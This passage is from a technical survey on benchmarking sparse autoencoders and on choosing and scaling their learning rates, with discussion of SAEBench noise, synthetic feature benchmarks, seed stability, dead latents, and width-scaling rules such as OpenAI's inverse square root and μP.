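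Chanin (2026) audited this benchmark and the others in SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite for SAEs, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. The first test scored one trained SAE five times with different evaluation seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about $3.93\,s$ before the gap is reliable at the 95% level. This threshold is 0.008 for sae-probes accuracy with five latents, and 0.035 for an older probing benchmark with only five datasets and one latent per probe. Both thresholds account only for evaluation noise, and retraining adds more.

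Chanin then trained four deliberately different SAEs and divided the spread in their scores by the jitter from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4–6.6 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for a score based on automatic explanations of latents. A harder test used four SAEs that differed in one minor setting, with three training seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the four variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine others, a different variant came out best with each seed. Modest changes in an optimizer setting probably have effects of about this size, so you could learn very little about which setting is better from a single run measured on one of those nine scores.

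Two SAEBench scores are misleading as well as noisy, and Chanin advises against using either. Spurious correlation removal measures how far switching off selected latents removes a bias from a classifier. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching them off damages one classifier while leaving others intact. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training went on, so using them to choose a training length would favor hardly training at all.

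Even the best probing benchmark misses some flaws in SAEs. It uses only the encoder, so it can't detect a bad decoder. Shuffling all the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE changed its score on the older probing benchmark only from 0.858 to 0.857. A random encoder with the same L0 still scored 0.744. Probing accuracy also saturates. On synthetic data with known features, it was above 0.99 with 16 latents for nearly every trained SAE, even though the SAEs' similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

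### Three widths by four token budgets

The Goodfire study shows how much sae-probes scores vary from noise when whole runs are repeated. Full-precision runs that differed only in their seed had a spread of 0.0056 AUROC on Gemma 2 2B and 0.0040 on Qwen2.5-3B. The two runs with nearly the same explained variance differed by 0.0084 AUROC, so chanind-goodfire attributes most of the variation to fitting the probes rather than training the SAEs.

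The same study trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma at three widths and four token budgets. Each cell below gives the probing AUROC, then the SAE's error on a class of rare, unusually large activation vectors divided by its error on ordinary tokens. The training data excluded that class.

| Width | 114M tokens | 227M tokens | 455M tokens | 909M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.7853; 8× | 0.7859; 15× | 0.7835; 33× | 0.7847; 147× |
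| 131,072 | 0.7895; 20× | 0.7835; 40× | 0.7918; 51× | 0.7783; 568× |
| 524,288 | 0.7775; 270× | 0.7800; 304× | 0.7747; 5,508× | 0.7812; 2,286× |

Across twelve SAEs, probing scores ranged from 0.7747 to 0.7918. This difference of 0.0171 is below 0.0284, the smallest difference the comparison could detect, so a sixteenfold change in width and an eightfold change in the amount of data had no detectable effect on probing scores. The relative error on rare large inputs varied 690-fold across the same SAEs.

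Ten of the twelve cells behind that figure are single runs, and all twelve used low-precision optimizer averages, which make this error worse. In full precision, the error also rose from 2.8 to 17 times the ordinary error when the width went from 32,768 to 131,072. The SAEs never trained on these tokens, so how much the failure matters depends on whether anyone will apply the dictionary to them. Even so, the flat probing scores are poor evidence that width and training length don't matter.

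### Synthetic data with known features

SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, replaces the language model with a generator whose features are known. It has 16,384 feature directions $f_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions, and it builds each activation vector as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i f_i + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant offset and most of the strengths $c_i$ are zero. About 34 features are active in an average sample. The commonest has a base firing rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, with a power law in between. Some 10,880 of the features form trees, in which a feature can fire only when its parent does and excludes its siblings, much as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and rules out "poodle". Weak random correlations link the features further.

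The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, on the view that real dictionaries are also narrower than the number of features in the model. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) scores how well its decoder directions $d_j$ match the true ones:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lvert d_j \cdot f_{\pi(j)}\rvert .$$

All directions have length one, and $\pi$ pairs each latent with a different feature to maximize the total. A second score, F1, treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and penalizes both false alarms and misses.

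Better reconstruction did not mean better feature recovery on this benchmark. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed best but recovered features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. These results compare SAE designs, but changing the learning rate might also improve reconstruction while worsening recovery.

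Synthetic activations are useful for testing optimizer settings because one can count the features a high learning rate loses, check whether they are the rare ones, and then halve every firing rate to see whether the best learning rate changes. This is not possible with real activations. A run takes 15–20 minutes on one H100 GPU, and for most SAE designs the spread over five seeds was too small to see in the plots. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not run such a sweep, and trained every SAE with a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 1,024.

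Real activations may also contain structure that the generator lacks, such as features that are not single directions. Results can also depend heavily on the generator. Choi and colleagues used synthetic data in which all features were equally common, and the average similarity between TopK directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288. They trained for five passes over a million samples, whereas SynthSAEBench used 200 million samples, so short training may explain part of the drop.

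### How far dictionaries differ between seeds

The true features behind real activations are unknown, and the nearest substitute for them is agreement between runs trained with different seeds. Choi and colleagues found that, in their synthetic data, this agreement correlated with true recovery at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. Agreement doesn't prove recovery, because a method could make the same mistake in every run.

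In the largest study of agreement between runs, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their initialization. Each had 16,384 latents and a k of 64, and was trained on a billion tokens. Two latents matched if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Training on 10 billion tokens only reduced the unstable share to about 8%. ReLU SAEs with a similar L0 were far more stable, with 81% of latents stable and 0.3% unstable, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

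In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of latents recurred in all three seeds on the small model Pythia-70m at a k of 64, 56% at 128 and 3.4% at 256. They used a learning rate of 10⁻³ throughout, and at a k of 256 only 21% of latents fired often enough to analyse. Poor tuning could therefore partly explain the 3.4%. Both studies also trained every seed on the same data in the same order, which probably makes the runs agree more than fully independent ones would.

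Published overlap figures are hard to compare because the criteria differ. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a loose criterion, which requires only a similar decoder direction in the other run, and a strict one, which also requires the encoder directions to match. Similar directions also don't guarantee similar behaviour. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between matched decoder directions for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, but the sets of latents that fired on the same token overlapped by only 40%.

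These differences barely affect reconstruction error. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off unstable latents, the explained variance hardly changed, even though they removed four times as many latents as when they switched off stable ones. So two runs can have nearly equal error but noticeably different dictionaries. If halving the learning rate replaces 40% of the latents, a new seed might have replaced just as many.

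### What a sensitivity claim has to report

A study comparing optimizer settings should report the L0 of every run, compare errors at the same L0 and width or at values interpolated from a sweep of λ, and use several seeds per setting. By Chanin's formula, averaging three seeds per setting lowers the smallest reliable difference from 3.9 to about 2.3 standard deviations. (Chanin gives 1.6, which holds only if the noise level is known exactly.) The standard deviation must come from retrained SAEs, because rescoring one SAE misses the variation from training.

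Reconstruction error can detect small effects, but a comparison of settings should also include a measure of the latents themselves, such as sae-probes or agreement between seeds. If the dictionary will be used on rare inputs, the comparison should also include the error on those inputs. Anyone who claims that a setting makes no difference should state the smallest difference their test could have detected.

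## Setting the learning rate at one width

In most published learning-rate sweeps, a high rate leaves more dead latents. It is much less clear how precisely the rate has to be set, because few sweeps include a measure of dictionary quality at each rate.

### How a high rate kills latents

When a latent fires too strongly, the reconstruction overshoots along its decoder direction. The gradient then lowers the latent's pre-activation on those tokens, as does an L1 penalty. At a low learning rate, the latent just fires a little less, but at a high one, a single step can change the encoder direction or offset so much that the pre-activation becomes negative on every token. From then on, the latent gets no gradient that could reverse the step. Adam's momentum also keeps lowering the pre-activation. With β₁ = 0.9, the leftover average of past gradients can add the equivalent of about nine more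 full steps in the same direction.

*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) estimates how far one Adam step can move a pre-activation. The paper is mainly about game-playing agents, but it includes SAEs trained on GPT-2. Adam changes each weight by at most about the learning rate α, so if the input's coordinates have size around 1 and all $d$ weight changes push the pre-activation the same way, it moves by about αd. An encoder direction of length one gives pre-activations of around 1 on such inputs. Rescaling the inputs changes the movement and the pre-activation equally, so their ratio stays at about αd. GPT-2 small has $d = 768$ and a typical weight of 0.036, which gives the following estimates.

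| Learning rate | Largest shift in one step, relative to a typical pre-activation | Fewest steps needed to change a weight by its own typical size |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.008 | 3,600 |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 0.04 | 720 |
| 3×10⁻⁴ | 0.23 | 120 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.77 | 36 |
| 3×10⁻³ | 2.3 | 12 |

A latent dies only if its pre-activation becomes negative on all tokens, including those outside the batch. Weight changes that add up on one input mostly cancel on an unrelated input, so the pre-activation shifts about √768, or 28, times less there. But if all the input vectors share a large constant offset, the changes add up on every token, and one step can kill the latent.

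Norton's GPT-2 experiments fit this account. The SAEs had 6,144 latents and trained for 20,000 steps on activations with γ = 0.9, where γ is the length of the mean vector relative to the spread of the data. Norton then raised γ to four and eight times that value. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, most of the latents that ended up dead had been alive at the start, and most of those died within the first 50 steps. According to the table, 50 steps is long enough to rewrite an encoder direction completely. At 3×10⁻³, subtracting the mean vector cut the share of dead latents from 41% to 0.5%. Norton cautions that the sparsity penalty complicates these tests.

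If αd is what matters, the highest safe rate should be inversely proportional to $d$, so a model with four times as many numbers per activation vector would tolerate only a quarter of the rate. Norton's first test of this on SAEs failed. In a corrected version, the rate that keeps a given number of latents alive fell as $d^{-0.97}$, close to the predicted $d^{-1}$. This is weak support, because the test was corrected after it had failed.

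Centring the data removes only part of the risk of a high learning rate. Simon and colleagues report that a high rate can kill latents during training even when none are dead at the start. They also describe a wave of deaths specific to TopK on data with a large offset. The latents aligned with the mean vector first grow to reconstruct it and then shrink, and some fall below zero as they do. Higher rates make this shrinking more abrupt and kill more latents.

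At still higher rates, the loss diverges, meaning that it climbs instead of falling. A full Adam step moves a direction of $d$ weights by α√d, where α is the learning rate. With $d = 768$, a step at a rate of 0.01 is more than a quarter of the length of a unit-length decoder direction, and a step at 0.1 is nearly three times its length. Each update then overshoots and adds more error than it removes.

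### What a low rate leaves unfinished

A low learning rate is safe for latents but slow. At 10⁻⁵, a weight takes at least 3,600 steps to change by its own typical size, and usually more, because the gradients seldom all point the same way. If the number of tokens is fixed, the run may end while many latents are still moving towards their final directions. The error or L0 is then higher than the same λ would give with longer training, which can be mistaken for the effect of a worse setting of the objective.

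The learned offsets can be further from converging than the weights, since 100,000 steps at 10⁻³ move an offset by at most 100 units. The mean vector of AlphaFold3's raw activations has a length of about 80,000, and Simon and colleagues found that $b_{\text{pre}}$ had covered less than 0.3% of the distance to that mean after 100,000 steps.

On data like this, raising the learning rate can reduce the number of dead latents, because $b_{\text{pre}}$ reaches the mean sooner. Simon and colleagues swept the rate over two orders of magnitude on synthetic data with a γ of 40. Without centring, more than 84% of latents were dead at every rate except the highest. A sweep on uncentred data may therefore select a rate that suits the offset but is too high for everything else, so it makes sense to centre the data before tuning the rate.

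### Sweeps on language models

The earliest of these comparisons, in Arthur Conmy's *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, is informal. Conmy trained ReLU autoencoders on a one-layer language model, many of them with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. Lower learning rates killed fewer latents early on, but those runs seemed to settle at a higher L0 without recovering more of the language model's loss. He therefore chose 1.2×10⁻³, slightly above the 10⁻³ that Bricken and colleagues used.

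Conmy acknowledges that this is weak evidence. He assembled the comparison afterwards from runs he had stopped very early, he does not state the lower rates, and the differences did not seem large. He ranked the learning rate fourth of five training choices, behind width, resampling and warmup. Early stopping could explain the main finding, since L0 usually falls during the first part of training and a run with a lower rate would have had further left to fall when he stopped it. His recipe also resampled dead latents up to four times per run, which makes a high rate less harmful than it would be without a way to revive them.

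Google DeepMind found learning rates of 0.001 and 0.00075 indistinguishable on its ReLU baselines. These rates differ by a factor of only 1.33, so the result rules out little besides a very sharp optimum.

The most detailed sweep on a language model is in an appendix to Braun, Taylor and colleagues' *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). They trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, using about 410 million tokens per run and a batch size of 16,384, without resampling. They compared the usual reconstruction loss with two end-to-end losses, which train the SAE to keep the language model's predictions the same when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

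Raising the learning rate above the paper's default of 5×10⁻⁴ reduced the number of live latents at the same increase in the language model's loss. This happened with all three training losses and at all three layers, and the effect was larger for the end-to-end losses. Up to an unspecified limit, higher rates could also improve the trade-off between L0 and language-model loss when few latents were active, but the trade-off was similar or worse when many were active.

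Braun and colleagues count fewer live latents as an advantage, because a smaller dictionary takes less work to analyse. That is right if the missing latents are duplicates. Losing latents that stand for rare features would be a drawback, but it would hardly change the language model's average loss. The sweep did not score the latents themselves, so its results cannot distinguish the two cases.

They kept the default rate anyway because, at higher rates, L0 fell at first and then rose steadily for the rest of training, especially in later layers. They suggest that a schedule on λ might fix this, but did not test it.

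### Why λ belongs in the same sweep

When sparse autoencoders are trained with a sparsity penalty, the learning rate changes L0 even if λ stays fixed, so errors at the same λ are not comparable across learning rates. Conmy's runs with low learning rates ended with a higher L0. Braun and colleagues' runs with high learning rates could also end with a higher L0, but for a different reason.

λ also kills latents by itself. In layer 2 of GPT-2, Braun and colleagues' standard SAE had about 41,000 live latents at λ = 0.8 and 18,000 at λ = 4, while L0 fell from 73.5 to 18.4. Both main runs used the default learning rate. The penalty and the rate work together here. When λ outweighs a latent's contribution to the reconstruction on most tokens, its gradients nearly all point down, and Adam takes close to full-sized steps in that direction. A rate that is safe under a weak penalty can then be too high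 under a strong one.

That is a reason to expect lower learning rates to do better at high sparsity, but Braun and colleagues found that higher rates helped there and were neutral or harmful at low sparsity. Their measure did not account for whether latents stayed alive, which may explain the difference. The ranking of learning rates depended on the sparsity level, so a sweep at a single λ can select a rate that performs worse than others at the target L0.

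Sweeping both the learning rate and the L1 coefficient still goes wrong if the selection rule ignores L0. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a study of vision models, tried five learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ with five L1 coefficients from 3×10⁻⁵ to 3×10⁻³, and selected by reconstruction error on held-out data. A weaker penalty almost always lowers that error, so this rule tends to select the smallest L1 coefficient on the grid and the learning rate that gives the lowest error with it.

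Training with several values of λ at each learning rate allows a comparison at equal L0 but multiplies the number of runs. The controller that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use to hold L0 at a target could replace the sweep over λ, so that each rate needs only one run. But the controller needs at least 2,300 steps to double λ, so a short run with a poor starting value can end before L0 reaches the target. In TopK designs, it is fair to choose the rate with the lowest error at a given $k$ and width.

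### Sweeps that also score the features

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) selected their SAEs by feature quality. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on 100 million image patches from DINOv3, a vision model, in batches of 16,384, or about 6,100 steps. They tried 24 combinations of learning rate and λ, with learning rates that appear to run from 3×10⁻⁴ to 0.1. For each labelled class, such as "person", they found the single latent that best predicted it, then kept the SAE with the lowest prediction loss on the training images.

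This rule selected dictionaries that would have been rejected based on reconstruction error. The selected ReLU SAE had an L0 of 379 and left 17% of the variance unexplained. The selected Matryoshka SAE, the type that trains nested dictionaries, had an L0 of 6.5 and left 59% unexplained, but it had a reasonably good matching latent for 41% of the classes, compared with 26% for the ReLU SAE. The two SAEs differ in design, λ and possibly learning rate, so the learning rate may have played no part in the difference in matches.

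Beattie and colleagues do not break the scores down by learning rate, so readers can't tell how wide the range of good learning rates is. When they later trained TopK dictionaries on butterfly photographs, they tried only 3×10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 3×10⁻³, each at four values of $k$, presumably because the higher rates had not been worth repeating.

Simon and colleagues did measure feature quality at each learning rate in their synthetic sweep. With centred data, fewer than 6% of latents were dead at any rate in the hundredfold range. The average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest decoder direction was at least 0.98 at every rate. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the learning rate had little effect on feature quality.

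The task was probably too easy to support that conclusion for language models. By default, their generator has 100 equally common features in 50 dimensions, while the dictionary in this sweep had 8,192 latents. With so many latents, losing some would rarely leave a feature without a match, and there were no rare features to lose at a high learning rate. Their synthetic runs also lasted one to two million steps, long enough for training to converge even at a very low rate. On real activations, centring also kept the share of dead latents low at every rate, but they do not report the reconstruction error at each rate.

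### How far a rate can miss

The only direct measurement on a language model at two stated rates is Google DeepMind's factor of 1.33. Braun and colleagues' experiments with training length allow a rougher estimate for rates that are too low. Their standard SAE on layer 6 did about equally well with 200,000, 400,000 or 800,000 training sequences, but 50,000 were clearly too few. If unfinished training is the only problem, halving the rate has about the same effect as halving the length of the run. By that reasoning, a 400,000-sequence run would probably have done as well at half their default rate, but not at an eighth of it.

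The highest usable learning rate depends heavily on the data. Norton's result at 3×10⁻³ suggests that centring can reduce the share of latents that die at that rate from two in five to almost none, but it does not show that the surviving latents are as good as those trained at a lower rate.

On centred data, missing the best learning rate by a factor of two probably makes reconstruction only slightly worse, but no sweep on a language model has tested whether the features are equally insensitive. If they are, a grid with threefold steps is sufficiently fine, because its nearest point is always within a factor of about 1.7 of the best rate. With the fivefold steps in the *Concepts from Representations* grid, the nearest point can be off by a factor of up to 2.2.

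## Carrying a learning rate to a wider dictionary

Sweeping the learning rate at the final width often takes too much compute. A dictionary with 16 times as many latents needs about 16 times as much compute per training token, and it also needs more tokens. The usual alternative is to tune the rate on narrow dictionaries and use a formula to scale it to the wide one, but the available formulas differ widely. For a 16-fold increase in width, some leave the rate unchanged, one divides it by 4, and another divides most rates by 16.

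### OpenAI's inverse square root

The formula in widest use comes from Gao and colleagues. They varied the learning rate and the number of latents together, trained TopK SAEs until the loss stopped falling, and recorded how many tokens each run needed. The largest learning rate that still converged was inversely proportional to the square root of the width:

$$\alpha_{\max}(n) = \alpha_{\max}(n_0)\,\sqrt{\frac{n_0}{n}} .$$

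Quadrupling the dictionary width halves the learning rate. Gao and colleagues also fitted power laws for the learning rate on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, averaging over several values of $k$. They warn that the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the sweeps were coarse and the number of tokens a run needs depends on its learning rate.

A coarse learning-rate sweep leaves the scaling exponent uncertain. The grid for the ReLU baselines went up in factors of two, from 5×10⁻⁵ to 4×10⁻⁴. If the TopK grids were similar, the best grid point at each width could miss the true optimum by a factor of √2 in either direction, and the ratio between two widths could be off by a factor of 2. Over a 16-fold range of widths, a measured exponent of 0.5 could then reflect a true exponent anywhere from roughly 0.25 to 0.75. Fitting several widths and averaging over $k$ narrows this range, but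 0.5 would still be hard to distinguish from 0.4 or 0.6.

The square-root rule describes the largest learning rate that converges, which isn't the same as the best rate. Using it to move a tuned rate to a wider dictionary assumes that the best rate stays a fixed fraction of the largest one. That is plausible, and Gao and colleagues extrapolated a trend in the best rates to choose settings for their large runs. But they didn't train their 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence, so that run doesn't test the rule at that width.

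The stopping rule affects the best learning rate as much as a large change in width does. The best rate for training to convergence is about a quarter of the best rate for a compute budget, and by the square-root rule, using 16 times as many latents would reduce the rate by the same factor. The gap probably arises because a short run needs large steps to get near the best weights in time, while a long run at a constant rate is eventually limited by how much the weights fluctuate around those values.

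### Anthropic's power law in compute

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues tied the learning rate to the compute budget instead of the width. They first held the learning rate fixed and swept the number of latents and the number of steps to find the pair with the lowest loss at each budget. Then they swept the learning rate at several of these pairs. The best rate fell approximately as a power of the budget, and they extrapolated this trend to larger runs. For the final dictionaries, they swept a narrow range of rates based on the trend and kept the one with the lowest training loss.

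It is tempting to read this as a second confirmation that wider dictionaries need lower rates. It isn't one, because the width and the number of steps $S$ both grow with the budget $C$. Suppose that $n \propto C^{a}$ and $S \propto C^{b}$, where $a + b = 1$ because compute is proportional to $nS$. If the best rate depends on both as $n^{-p}S^{-q}$, then

$$\alpha^{*} \propto C^{-(ap+bq)} .$$

A sweep along this path measures only $ap + bq$. Templeton and colleagues found that the best width grows somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so this example uses $a = 0.55$ and $b = 0.45$. A learning rate that falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ regardless of run length then gives an exponent of 0.275, and so does one that falls as $S^{-0.61}$ regardless of width. Templeton and colleagues don't report the value of their exponent, so other groups can copy the procedure but not the number.

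OpenAI's measurement has a milder version of the same problem, because its wider dictionaries also took more tokens to converge. But a learning rate that is too high usually makes the loss diverge early, so run length probably affects OpenAI's limit less than it affects Anthropic's optimum.

Anthropic's procedure has two further weak points. The first sweep used one learning rate for every width, and if that rate suited narrow dictionaries better than wide ones, the sweep would have underestimated the best width. The final selection used only the training loss, which did not prevent most features in the largest dictionary from ending up dead.

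### Maximal update parametrization

Both of these rules come from curve fitting. Maximal update parametrization (μP), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead derives how settings should change with width, so that a learning rate tuned on a narrow network also suits a wide one. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) lists three quantities whose size should not depend on width: the pre-activations at initialization, and the network's output and its features during training.

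For an SAE, the third condition and the second lead to different answers for the encoder and the decoder. By the same reasoning as in Norton's estimate, one Adam step with learning rate α shifts the pre-activation of latent $i$ by at most about

$$\lvert\Delta a_i\rvert \le \alpha \sum_{l=1}^{d} \lvert x_l\rvert .$$

The width $n$ does not appear, because adding latents does not lengthen any latent's input. The encoder can keep its learning rate.

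Each coordinate of the reconstruction, by contrast, is a sum over latents. If $m$ latents are active with an average activation of $\bar z$, a step in the decoder weights shifts coordinate $j$ by at most

$$\lvert\Delta \hat x_j\rvert \le \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i = \alpha\, m\, \bar z .$$

These shifts tend to add up on a given token, because the gradient moves the decoder direction of every active latent towards the same missing part of the input. In an ordinary hidden layer, a fairly constant fraction of the units is active, so $m$ grows in proportion to $n$, and α has to fall as $1/n$ to keep the combined shift the same size.

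Under the general μP rule for Adam, a matrix's learning rate is inversely proportional to its fan-in, the number of inputs each of its outputs sums over. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) states the rule for hidden layers as a base rate divided by the width. *LpWM* (2026), a paper on world models, applies the division only to matrices whose fan-in grows with the hidden width and keeps the other rates unchanged. In an SAE, only the decoder's fan-in grows with the dictionary width.

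The rule has worked fairly well on ordinary networks. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), the best learning rate at a model width of 128 was also near-optimal at widths up to 1,024, with a loss difference of at most 0.8%. In the *LpWM* experiments, rates transferred with occasional exceptions.

There are reasons besides the number of active latents to doubt that this record carries over to SAEs. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves transfer for linear networks in which only the square middle matrices learn, while the first and last matrices stay at their starting values. An SAE has only a first and a last matrix, so it has none of the matrices that learn in the proof. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also reports that, in recent work, μP transfer holds mainly early in training, and that extending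 it requires adjusting weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. SAEs trained to convergence run well past the early stage, and Anthropic's 2025 recipe uses no weight decay.

### Pollak's table for a JumpReLU SAE

Tom Pollak's blog post *Applying μTransfer to Scale Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) works out a μP table for a JumpReLU SAE. The table divides the learning rate and initial variance of the encoder weights, decoder weights, encoder offsets and thresholds by $r$, the ratio of the new width to the old. It leaves both unchanged for the decoder offset and multiplies the whole output by $1/r$. The example code doubles the width of a GPT-2 dictionary from 12,288 to 24,576 latents and halves the learning rate from 10⁻³ to 5×10⁻⁴.

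Pollak reports no training runs, and parts of the derivation are still marked as unfinished. Some of it also looks wrong.

The post shows that the variance of the encoder's pre-activations does not depend on the number of latents, so by μP's logic the encoder's learning rate needs no correction. The post still divides that rate by $r$, arguing that the gradient of the encoder matrix grows with width. But the total gradient grows mainly because the matrix has more rows, and Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately.

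Multiplying the output by $1/r$ and dividing the decoder's learning rate by $r$ corrects the decoder twice, while μP requires only one correction. The multiplier already reduces the effect of each decoder step, so the rate does not need to be divided as well. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* treats the two as alternatives, and scales the final layer's learning rate instead of using the output multiplier. With both corrections, a decoder step in a dictionary 16 times wider has 1/256 of its former effect on the output per active latent, at the same activations. The SAE also has to make its activations or decoder directions 16 times larger to undo the multiplier, using smaller steps.

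### Only k latents are active

The more basic problem is the assumption that the number of active units grows with width. That holds for the hidden layer of an ordinary network, but TopK fixes the number at $k$, and people who train the other designs usually aim for a similar L0 at every width. Put $m = k$ into the decoder bound above and it becomes

$$\lvert\Delta \hat x_j\rvert \le \alpha\, k\, \bar z ,$$

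from which $n$ has disappeared. With encoder and decoder directions that start at length one, the pre-activations and the output also start at a size that hardly depends on width. So μP's own conditions, applied to a network with $k$ active latents, give no reason to lower the learning rate for a wider dictionary. They would favour lowering it when $k$ rises.

Sparse μP corrects learning rates for a different kind of sparsity from an SAE's. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024) covers networks in which a random, fixed set of weights is zero. The method adjusts starting values and learning rates for the smaller number of remaining connections. With 99.2% of the weights at zero, it lowered a language model's loss by up to 11.9% relative to the standard parametrization. In an SAE, all the weights are present, but most activations are zero, in a different pattern for each token. Mixture-of-experts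 models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, are a closer match. However, the looped-model transfer test varied the width of the model, whereas widening an SAE would be equivalent to adding experts while keeping the number used per token fixed.

If μP with $k$ active latents implies a constant rate, why did OpenAI measure a square root? Gao and colleagues report the rule without deriving it. One possible explanation is gradient noise, which μP's bounds leave out. In a batch of $B$ tokens, the average latent fires $Bk/n$ times. With OpenAI's batch of 131,072 tokens and $k = 32$, that is 128 times at a width of 32,768 but only 8 times at 524,288. An average over fewer firings is noisier relative to the useful part of the gradient, and Adam rescales the sum of the two to a standard size. Near the end of training, if θ is a weight's distance from its best value, each step is roughly

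$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\left(c\,\sqrt{\frac{Bk}{n}}\;\theta + \xi\right),$$

where ξ is random noise of size about 1 and $c$ is a constant. The first term in the brackets pulls the weight back, and the second kicks it around. The two balance when the variance of θ is about

$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta) \approx \frac{\alpha}{2c}\sqrt{\frac{n}{Bk}} .$$

Keeping the jitter constant as the dictionary widens therefore requires α to fall as 1/√n.

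The match with OpenAI's exponent is encouraging but far from conclusive. The argument describes jitter late in training, so it applies more naturally to the best learning rate than to the largest rate at which training converges. It also assumes that every latent fires with average frequency, but common latents may fire about as often in a wide dictionary as in a narrow one. The argument makes two testable predictions. If batch size grows in proportion to width, the best rate should stay the same. At a fixed width, the best rate should rise with $k$, whereas the μP bound implies that it should fall. OpenAI's published fits average over $k$, so they don't show whether the best rate rises or falls with it.

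### From 32,768 to 524,288 latents

Suppose a sweep at 32,768 latents selected a learning rate of 4×10⁻⁴, and the final dictionary will have 524,288 latents, 16 times as many. The rules give the following rates.

| Rule | Encoder rate | Decoder rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 1/√n | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Pollak's table | 2.5×10⁻⁵ | 2.5×10⁻⁵ |
| μP by fan-in, assuming active latents grow with width | 4×10⁻⁴ | 2.5×10⁻⁵ |
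| μP's conditions with k active latents | 4×10⁻⁴ | 4×10⁻⁴ |

Anthropic's rule gives no entry, because it needs a compute budget and an exponent.

The square-root rule is the best starting point of these because it is the only one in the table based on SAE training runs. Exponents between 0.25 and 0.75 give rates between 5×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁴, a range that a sweep of three values can cover. If even that takes too much compute, it is safer to err on the low side. If 10⁻⁴ is right, a run at 2.5×10⁻⁵ would need perhaps four times as many steps, and its loss would still be falling when it stopped. A run at 4×10⁻⁴ could diverge or kill latents, and extra steps wouldn't reliably revive them.

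All of this assumes both runs use the same stopping rule. If the narrow sweep used a compute budget and the wide run will train to convergence, OpenAI's factor of 4 lowers the rate again, from 10⁻⁴ to 2.5×10⁻⁵, which happens to be Pollak's value. In the opposite case, the two factors cancel and the rate stays at 4×10⁻⁴. A report that a wide dictionary trained well at one of these rates is therefore weak evidence for any rule unless it also gives the lengths of the narrow and wide runs.

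### Who uses the square root, and who has tested it

The square root has spread mainly through software defaults, including the one in EleutherAI's sparsify library. The dictionary_learning library uses it for TopK and BatchTopK, according to the copy that Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) released with *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Its formula is

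$$\alpha = 2\times10^{-4}\,\sqrt{\frac{16{,}384}{n}},$$

which gives 1.4×10⁻⁴ at 32,768 latents and 3.5×10⁻⁵ at 524,288. A comment in the code credits the scaling law to OpenAI's figure. The same library's ReLU and gated trainers default to one fixed rate at every width, 10⁻³ for Anthropic's April 2024 version of the ReLU design and 3×10⁻⁴ for a gated variant.

There is as much reason to doubt the constant in that formula as the square root. If the constant also comes from OpenAI's figure, it is a learning rate for training to convergence with batches of 131,072 tokens, whereas many users of the library train for a fixed and much shorter time with far smaller batches.

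Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) set their learning rates by the OpenAI law in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*. A Switch SAE consists of several smaller SAEs, called experts, and a router that sends each activation vector to one of them. The paper gives a single training length, 100,000 steps with a batch size of 8,192, and describes the dictionaries in one comparison as trained to convergence. The reported sweep varies the weight of a term that balances the load between experts, not the learning rate.

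It is unclear whether the rule should use a Switch SAE's total width or the width of one expert. With eight experts of 24,576 latents each, using the total of 196,608 lowers the rate by a factor of 2.8. The noise argument is a reason to use the total, because each expert sees only about an eighth of the tokens. However, the choice could change how Switch SAEs compare with ordinary TopK dictionaries if the TopK dictionaries are nearer to their best rate.

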